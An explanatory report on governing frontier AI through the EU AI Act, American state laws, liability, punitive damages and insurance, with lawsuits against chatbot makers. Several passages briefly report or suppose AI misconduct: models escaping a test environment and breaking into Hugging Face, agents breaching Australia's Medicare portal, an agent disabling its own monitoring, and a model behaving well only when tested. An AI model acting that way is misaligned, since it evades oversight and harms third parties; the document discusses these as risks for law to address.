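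The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, applies the same method to software. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with recent amendments marked, shows that the law covers companies that sell AI in the EU even if they are based elsewhere. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

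### From design to sale

Under the high-risk rules, a company that sells employers a program for ranking job applicants must list the harms it can foresee, including harms from likely misuse, then reduce them and test the result. For example, the program could rank women too low because it learned from the records of firms that mostly hired men. To look for bias, the company may analyse sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if no other data will do. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

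The company also writes technical documentation covering the program's design, training data, test results and known weaknesses. The program has to keep logs, come with instructions for employers, and let a person overrule it.

The next step is the conformity assessment. For hiring software, the company does this itself, without an outside body, according to *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements and uses the documentation to judge whether the program does too. It then confirms that it designed the program, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes.

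The company can now sign its declaration, add the CE mark, enter the program in an EU database and start selling. After that, it must keep collecting evidence of how the program performs. If it learns that the program has caused illegal discrimination, it must tell the authorities within 15 days. A substantial change to the program requires a new assessment.

Some products need an outside check. A company that sells facial recognition can assess itself only if it has followed official standards in full. Otherwise, including when no standards exist, it must hire a "notified body", a private assessor that a government has accepted as competent. AI inside a product that already needs an outside check, as many medical devices do, goes through that check. The Commission can also extend outside checks to hiring and the other self-assessed uses, but it must consider whether there are enough assessors.

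### What applies in December 2026

The hiring company does not have to do any of this yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, six days before most of them were due to apply.

| Rules | Starting date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
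| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Yes; older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
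| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | No |

According to the amending law, the delay was due to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

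Some systems will be exempt even after the new dates. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring program before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model enters this class if its training computation passes a threshold or if the Commission decides that it belongs there. The Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American figure.

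artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the duties. The developer must test the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect both the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

These are aims, like the rule that a toy must not choke a child, and no official standard yet turns them into tests. A code of practice fills the gap for now. Independent experts drafted it with comments from industry and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a plan for managing four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests each model against that limit, and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic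 and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other means that it meets its duties. Signing doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following an official standard, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

The AI Office can ask developers for documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also request access to the model, including its source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The higher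 figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above 500 million euros.

The AI Office started cautiously. It sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer. That might be enough to examine the few frontier models, but hardly enough to repeat the developers' tests on each one. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and funding of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

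Under these rules, a developer could release a model even if it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. It would have to assess the risk, add safeguards, and provide its evidence and reasoning, but it would not have to wait for approval. The burden of justifying intervention would fall on the Commission, which could demand stronger safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

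If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer would have to report the incident. If the shutdown harmed nobody, the developer might not have to report it, because the Act counts disruption to critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible".

The Act is less clear about accidents before release. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet the duties for systemic risk include risks that arise from a model's development. If an unreleased model caused a breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, the Act might or might not cover it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers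 share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have lighter laws, built around safety plans that developers write themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three follow the same template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

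| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
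| Main addition | First law of its kind | A state office that can write further rules | A yearly audit by an outside firm |

In December 2026 only California's law applies. It gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

None of the three laws gives officials the power to block or recall a dangerous model. In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own plan, hides an incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. If the developer did none of these things, the law gives the state no remedy, however dangerous the model is. New York can do somewhat more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The legislature first passed a stronger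 bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) recounts that the final version replaced much of that bill's text with California's.

In Illinois, an auditor will check each year whether large developers have followed their plans, so the state may discover a failure before anyone is hurt. New York's legislature had approved a similar audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped during negotiations in which industry had a strong influence.

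Like the annual audits in the proposed FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer's plan says it will hold back any model that doubles novices' success at a biology task, while another's promises "appropriate safeguards". An auditor could easily tell whether the first developer had kept its promise, but would struggle to tell whether the second had. Publishing the plans partly offsets this incentive, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare them and ask why one is so vague.

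The state penalties are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The state laws are more useful as a source of information. After an incident, California officials would know what the developer had promised and could use its reports to write a stronger law.

### Approving changes in advance

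All these rules have to account for products that change after the first check. For medical software, the FDA does this with what it calls predetermined change control plans. A company normally needs the agency's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device.

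Such a plan has three parts, which the FDA set out in guidance it completed in December 2024. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it every year on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many strokes as the approved one, with no more false alarms, in a set of scans that the program has never seen. A version that passes can go to hospitals without a new application. If the maker wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to apply to the FDA again.

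The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the company planned and documented in the first conformity assessment don't require a new assessment. But for self-assessed systems, such as hiring software, the company approves its own plan.

The method suits a stroke program because one set of scans can show whether a new version is worse. Training a general-purpose model to program better could also make it better at hacking, and a plan that listed only the intended change would miss this side effect.

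A regulator could still use such plans for routine updates, letting a developer correct errors, add languages or strengthen filters without new approval. Each new version would have to score no higher than the approved one on tests of hacking and biology, and refuse at least as many harmful requests. Connecting the model to new tools or removing a filter would fall outside the plan. Developers could then release security fixes at once, and the regulator could save full reviews for larger changes. However, the plan would be only as good as its tests, and a customer who fine-tuned an open-weight model would not be following it.

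### Relying on the maker

The main advantage of product-safety rules is speed. A company can sell as soon as it has finished its own checks, so a shortage of officials doesn't hold up good products. Experts can revise a standard or code without waiting for a legislature. The EU's code of practice took less than a year to write, and an update could cover a danger that nobody had foreseen when the Act passed.

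A drawback of self-assessment is that the authority may not see weak evidence until something goes wrong. Carpenter and Ezell mention the AI Act's conformity assessment as a check on market entry that differs from approval. A company that assesses its own hiring program has to convince only itself that the program complies, because no regulator has a veto. It may even conclude that its product is not high-risk, although it must record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

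An outside assessor that checks paperwork and procedures can miss a dangerous product if it doesn't test the product itself. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with a CE mark while secretly filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. A German notified body had approved the company's quality system, but it announced its inspections in advance, and the company hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women.

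Missing standards are a more basic problem for AI. Nobody has settled, for example, how far a hiring program's error rates may differ between men and women. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver AI standards by April 2025. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The products stayed on sale in the meantime, whereas under drug approval a company without an accepted way to show that its product is safe cannot sell it.

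That was a reasonable choice for hiring software, because the harm from a bad program is usually limited and a court can often put it right, but it would be a poor one for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The duties for models with systemic risk took effect without standards, which suggests that European legislators saw this difference. Standards can also help a court decide whether a product was defective, which is an important question for software under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

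### What it means to recall a model

Product-safety law tolerates some mistakes before sale because authorities can have a bad product taken back. The AI Act defines recall of an AI system (a finished product) as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and withdrawal as stopping further supply. Article 93 applies both terms to general-purpose models, but the Act does not separately define them for models.

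Recalling a hosted model can be faster than recalling a physical product. The FDA needed almost all of its field staff to track down Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, while Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone soon after the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. Instead of shutting a model down, a developer can also disable web access, tighten a filter, return to an older version or block users in one country, which is less disruptive for hospitals and schools that depend on the model. But a recall doesn't reach stolen copies or undo what users have already learned from the model.

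Once a developer has published a model's weights, an authority can only withdraw the model. It can ask sites like Hugging Face to remove the files, order cloud companies to stop running them, and forbid businesses to build products on them. If 10,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99 percent deleted them when asked, that would be an excellent result for a toy recall, but 100 copies would remain, and anyone with one could make more. The 2026 amendment seems to allow for this limit in its new ban on sexual images. When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how the system was released, and the amendment specifically mentions open-source releases.

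Withdrawal can still work against ordinary faults. If an open-weight model discriminates against women, employers who want to obey the law will stop using it, and most of the harm will end. But a criminal planning to attack a hospital will keep their copy. To prevent that kind of harm, an authority has to find the danger before the developer publishes the weights, and current product-safety rules do not require the developer to delay publication while the authority checks.

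## How liability changes a developer's incentives

Under liability law, a company mostly decides for itself how careful to be, but has to pay for the harm it causes. The prospect of paying can influence its decisions at every stage, including training and internal use, even where no official has written a rule.

### Which precautions are worth their cost

Suppose a criminal might use a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, causing $100 million of harm. The developer can add filters, then monitoring, then a staff review of suspicious accounts:

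| Precautions | Cost | Chance of the attack | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Filters | $1 million | 4% | $4 million | $5 million |
| Filters and monitoring | $2.5 million | 2% | $2 million | $4.5 million |
| Filters, monitoring and staff review | $5 million | 1% | $1 million | $6 million |

Monitoring costs an extra $1.5 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. Staff review would cost another $2.5 million and prevent only $1 million of expected harm. In general, if *x* is the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *h* the harm, the best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

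Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory of how liability affects this choice. His survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) compares two rules. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, so its expected costs are the totals in the last column and it chooses filters and monitoring. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court requires. If the court requires filters and monitoring, a developer with both spends $2.5 million and owes nothing after an attack, while one with filters alone can expect to pay $5 million.

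In theory, then, both rules lead the developer to take the same care. But even with the right precautions, $2 million of expected harm remains in this example. The developer bears it under strict liability, while the hospital and its patients bear it under negligence unless they have insurance.

Negligence also requires the court to know more than strict liability does, because the court must decide which precautions were worth their cost and whether the developer took them. Tutt expected courts to find this difficult for algorithms. Their mistakes can make companies too careless or too cautious. Some safety efforts are hard for any court to judge, such as research and development, an example Shavell (2008) gives in a shorter article also called *Liability for Accidents*. Under strict liability, a developer that finds a safer way to train models pays less for accidents, even if no court could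 have determined that it should look for one.

### How much to release

A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how well the two rules control both. Negligence generally controls only how carefully people drive, because courts rarely ask whether a trip was worth making.

The liability rule can also determine whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a developer would earn $30 million from a new model after paying for every reasonable precaution, but the model would still cause $50 million of expected harm to other people. Under negligence, the careful developer keeps its $30 million and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million, so it holds the model back.

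Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability for frontier AI, partly because American courts do not count declining to build a system as a reasonable precaution that a developer should have taken (Weil 2024, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*). His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must already pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

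But strict liability can prevent a release that would do more good than harm. If the same model gave scientists and other users $100 million of benefits that the developer could not charge for, its total benefits would far exceed the $50 million of harm. The developer would still hold it back, because it would pay for all the harm but earn only part of the benefit. Shavell's basic model omits this problem because it includes only the benefit to the company or person causing the risk. The problem is a serious objection to strict liability for general-purpose AI models, whose benefits may spread widely.

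### Liability or regulation?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. For frontier AI, they do not all favor the same choice.

The first consideration is who knows more about the risk. Liability is better when companies know more than officials, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. Frontier developers know more about their own models, and according to an article in Lawfare, the technology may have outgrown a rule by the time regulators adopt it. This mostly favours liability. Biological weapons and foreign spies are partial exceptions, since governments have secret information about who might attack and how.

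The second is whether the company could pay for the damage. The largest developers could cover the damage from an attack on one hospital, though a start-up might not be able to. No developer could cover the damage from a pandemic, which strongly favours regulation over liability for catastrophes.

The third factor in choosing between liability and regulation is whether the company might escape a lawsuit. For misuse, this favours regulation, because a victim such as a hospital may never learn which model the criminal used. An accident caused by an AI agent running on the developer's own servers is easier to trace, using the developer's records.

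Shavell's last consideration is administrative cost. A regulator has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones, whereas a court acts only after harm. But Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability is probably cheaper than regulation for the thousands of ordinary products that use AI. The saving is small for frontier models, because a regulator would have only a few developers to examine.

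Together, the four considerations favour liability for ordinary harms that victims can trace and developers can pay for, but regulation for a pandemic, where developers' inability to pay matters more than their better knowledge of the risks. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

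Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung reached a similar view of AI, arguing that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, and that liability addresses this directly. For liability to work for catastrophes, he has to deal with companies that cannot pay the damages.

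### When a company cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The precaution is worthwhile because it would prevent $40 million in expected harm (2 percent of $2 billion).

A company with only $400 million of assets can't lose more than that, however bad the accident. To the company, the $10 million precaution is worth only 2 percent of $400 million, or $8 million, so skipping it saves money. The company would need at least $500 million of assets before the precaution paid for itself.

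Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that negligence can work better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, the company expects to lose $12 million without the precaution (3 percent of $400 million) and $14 million with it (the $10 million cost plus 1 percent of $400 million), so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability, so it spends the $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $12 million. This works only if a court would recognise that the precaution was necessary. With less than about $333 million of assets, the company would skip the precaution under either rule.

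Limited assets also encourage companies to take gambles they should refuse. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a system with a 50 percent chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the expected loss from killing 8 billion people is $80 billion, even without counting future generations. The gamble is therefore bad for the world, but it still attracts a developer whose assets limit what it can lose.

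A government could require companies to hold a minimum amount of money, make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, or threaten executives with prison. It could also charge a tax equal to the expected harm. In the $2 billion example, the tax would be $60 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. The company could afford either amount, and spending $10 million on the precaution would cut its tax by $40 million. But officials would have to know the chance of an accident beforehand. Weil doubts that anyone can measure this for a new AI model, and points out that if a government could, it might simply decide which models to allow.

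### Paying for disasters that did not happen

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that the developer also risked a disaster too large to pay for. These damages would charge the developer for that risk. According to Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

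In the simplest version, let *U* be the expected harm from such disasters and *q* the chance that the same fault first causes a smaller accident whose victim wins in court. The punitive award is then:

punitive damages = *U* / *q*

The developer pays this award with probability *q*, so its expected payment is *q* × *U*/*q* = *U*. Economists use the same method when victims often fail to sue. If only one in four victims wins compensation, a court can multiply the damages by four.

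Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so *U* is $1 billion. Suppose the system also has a 10 percent chance of first getting around its restrictions and doing $20 million of damage to a company's records. If that happened, the developer would owe $20 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages.

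Now suppose the developer could halve both risks for $300 million. If it had to pay only compensation, this would reduce its expected liability by $1 million, so it wouldn't take the precaution. With the punitive damages, the reduction would be about $501 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

Weil would have courts add punitive damages for a small accident only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against it would also reduce the risk of disaster. The added damages might be large for an agent that disables its own monitoring, but small or zero for a chatbot that invents a scandal about a politician. Weil warns that without this limit, companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely.

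### Would the punitive damages work?

The award may be too large to pay. If the system in the example also had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, that would add $80 billion to *U* and $800 billion to the award. Awards could be smaller if related accidents were common, because the total would be spread over more cases.

Weil accepts that his plan would not work very well if developers expected few warning cases. The incidents of 2026, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, suggest that badly behaved agents may provide many warnings. But these incidents did little measurable damage, and a court can't award damages unless an injured party sues. The problem is worse for biological weapons, because a novice who tries and fails to make a virus with a model's help may hurt nobody. The first successful lawsuit might therefore come after the disaster.

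Delay weakens the incentive further. If a company demands a 15 percent annual return on its money, a $1 billion payment due in ten years is equivalent to paying about $250 million today. Executives may also expect to have left by then. Weil's separate proposal for compulsory insurance would help, because a company pays its premium before an accident.

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and none has based them on injuries that never happened. Weil thinks courts have the power to change both rules but considers legislation more likely. Legislation would still be subject to the Constitution, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. The $10 billion award above would be 500 times the compensation. A law that set out the formula in advance would at least give developers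 fair warning. The government could instead fine developers. Shavell suggests fines as a supplement to damages in other cases, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

Finally, a jury would have to estimate a probability on which experts disagree enormously. Weil replies that juries can make large errors as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. He adds that a regulator also has to estimate the danger and then has to know what to do about it, which is a fair point against detailed safety rules. But a regulator can require an obviously worthwhile precaution without deciding whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. By contrast, Weil's formula would make the award 100 times larger at the higher probability.

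### Compulsory insurance

A company with $400 million of assets has little reason to buy $2 billion of insurance voluntarily, because four-fifths of the cover would be for losses it could not pay itself. A law could require it to buy the insurance anyway.

If the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution, a fair premium is $60 million without it and $20 million with it. The company saves $40 million by spending $10 million, so it takes the precaution. If the insurer can't see the difference, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured company gains nothing by being careful. Without insurance, the company would at least risk its own $400 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe precautions and weaken it when they can't.

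An insurer could check how a developer protects its weights, whether its filters are running, who can use unreleased models, and what outside testers have found. It would be harder to tell whether a model behaves well only during tests, or whether managers ignore warnings when a release is due. Licensed evaluators would face the same difficulties, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money. Its incentive to be strict stops at the policy's limit, because it pays nothing for harm above that.

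Weil would let the regulator decide how much insurance a developer must carry, based on the worst harm the regulator thinks the model could do. The developer could release the model if an insurer would sell it that coverage at a price it could afford. Weil prefers this to a yes-or-no decision by officials because the premium would make the developer weigh the expected harm against the value of the release. The requirement would also restrain developers who do not believe in catastrophic risk, since they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer. Weil's plan still centred on this requirement, alongside strict liability and punitive damages, in a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

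Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies tended to cap coverage at around $10 billion. At $10 million per death, that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry faced a similar limit in the 1950s. Insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and companies were reluctant to build reactors if a large accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available insurance, committed the government to cover another $500 million, and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

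Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool paid for by the industry. An operator of a large plant now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. Operators are not liable for costs above that amount, but Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

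Each nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, so it has a reason to care about safety at other plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants, although fear of new regulation and public opposition probably mattered more than the shared liability.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar pool for frontier AI. If one developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the others would cover the rest, and riskier companies would pay larger shares. A formula could estimate each company's riskiness from its computing power, AI revenue and similar figures, much as the American deposit insurer sets charges for banks. Computing power and revenue are easy to measure, but they reflect a company's size more than its safety. Unless the formula also counted precautions, a developer that improved its filters would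 pay as much as before. The nuclear pool covers more than 90 reactors, but an AI pool might have only five or six large members, whose share prices could all collapse after the same disaster.

Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The American pool would cover only a small part of a loss that size, and the cap would leave most of the rest to victims and taxpayers. A cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The United States has never relied on insurance alone to control this danger; it also requires reactors to have a licence.

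### What insurers cover

In 2025 and 2026, some private insurers moved towards covering AI risks and others moved away from it. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Older policies often don't mention AI, so they may cover some of these claims.

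Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers losses when a system performs worse than its maker promised, and Armilla, a Canadian company, arranges cover through the Lloyd's market in London for businesses whose chatbots make costly mistakes. These products mainly suit deployers with ordinary losses, and frontier developers have found it harder to get enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower.

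An insurer can usually afford one large claim because its other customers are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. AI weakens that protection because, if thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could injure customers of all of them, and the insurer would have to pay every claim at once. A law requiring more cover than insurers are willing to sell would therefore act as a ban, unless the developers or the government paid for the rest.

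## Suing AI developers: negligence, strict liability and product liability

Liability can make developers more careful only if the people they injure can win in court. Suppose a woman has a stroke on the night a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. Her doctors cannot open her brain scan, so they treat her three hours late and she never walks again. The police recover the criminal's chats with the model but never catch the criminal, so she sues the developer.

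In the United States, a person harmed by an AI system could sue its developer for negligence, under product liability for a defective product, or under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity.

### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law recognises the damage.

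People generally have a duty not to expose others to unreasonable physical danger. But American courts hesitate to make one person pay for another's crime, and the developer would say that the criminal alone was responsible. The patient would reply that criminals often attack hospitals, so any sensible developer would have expected someone to try.

To prove a breach, she has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. Her lawyers might show that competitors' filters block the criminal's requests, or that the developer's testers had warned about such requests. A doctor accused of negligence can point to accepted medical practice, but AI developers have few settled practices, so the two sides' experts would probably disagree about what reasonable care required.

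Causation may be the hardest part. The patient must show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the attack. In the earlier hospital example, filters cut the chance of an attack from 10 percent to 4 percent, and monitoring cut it further to 2 percent. If the developer carelessly left out the filters, she can prove causation, because they would have stopped six attacks in ten. If it had filters but carelessly left out monitoring, she loses, as does every other victim in her position, because monitoring would have stopped only half of the remaining attacks, and the standard requires more than half. The developer then saves money by leaving out monitoring, even though monitoring is worth its cost.

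Her claim could succeed with better evidence. The chat records might show, for example, that the criminal made a request so obvious that any monitor would have caught it. But the developer could answer that the criminal would have got the same help from a rival's model.

Her paralysis clearly counts as damage. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence, so a shop that lost a day's sales because the hospital closed would have a much weaker claim. Nobody can sue for negligence unless someone has suffered damage, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal may have caused none.

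### Proving a defect

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In most states, bystanders as well as buyers can sue, which matters to the patient because she never used the model.

| Claim | What the patient must show | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | This copy differed from the design | Copies of a model are normally identical |
| Design defect | The design itself was unreasonably dangerous | Nobody designs each answer, and experts disagree about what a safer model would look like |
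| Failure to warn | A better warning would have prevented the harm | A warning would not have stopped a criminal |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is very dangerous even with reasonable care, and is not in common use | Training frontier models is rare, but using them is not |

California lets a claimant prove a design defect in two ways. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes this argument about ChatGPT. The second is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Drug approval also puts the burden of proof on the company, but without requiring an injury first.

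Courts that weigh risks against benefits usually ask whether a safer design was feasible. If a ladder breaks, an engineer can point to the rung that should have been thicker. AI developers may reply that no particular piece of programming produced the harmful answer. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists this objection among the unsettled questions in these cases.

Claimants have responded by suing over features that a company chose, such as a chatbot's memory, its habit of agreeing with users, or the lack of a filter. For example, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If the developer still has the old version, an expert could test such a claim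 by running the same conversation many times with the filter on and off, which would provide better evidence than most product cases have.

Product liability also doesn't cover services, so a surgeon who makes a mistake has to pay only if the mistake was careless. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings, and if judges agreed, the strict product liability claims would fail.

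Weil wants courts to apply the last theory in the table, abnormally dangerous activity, to frontier AI. That theory has played little part so far. None of the seven counts in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses it. Four of the counts make two accusations, defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The negligence counts can survive if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

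### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google that October. The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case.

A judge deciding a request to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would provide a remedy if they were. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had raised concerns about the technology in 2021. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge therefore could not consider any evidence of what Google had since done about those concerns.

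On 21 May 2025, Conway let the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims proceed. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose "from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

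The ruling was narrower than the announcement by Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case and said the decision made Character.AI's language model a product. A missing age check is a defect in the app, but a cruel sentence from a character might be an "expression", and Conway did not draw an exact line between the two. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes the case as part of a wider trend in which courts ask whether particular features are defective and reject the blanket argument that software cannot be a product.

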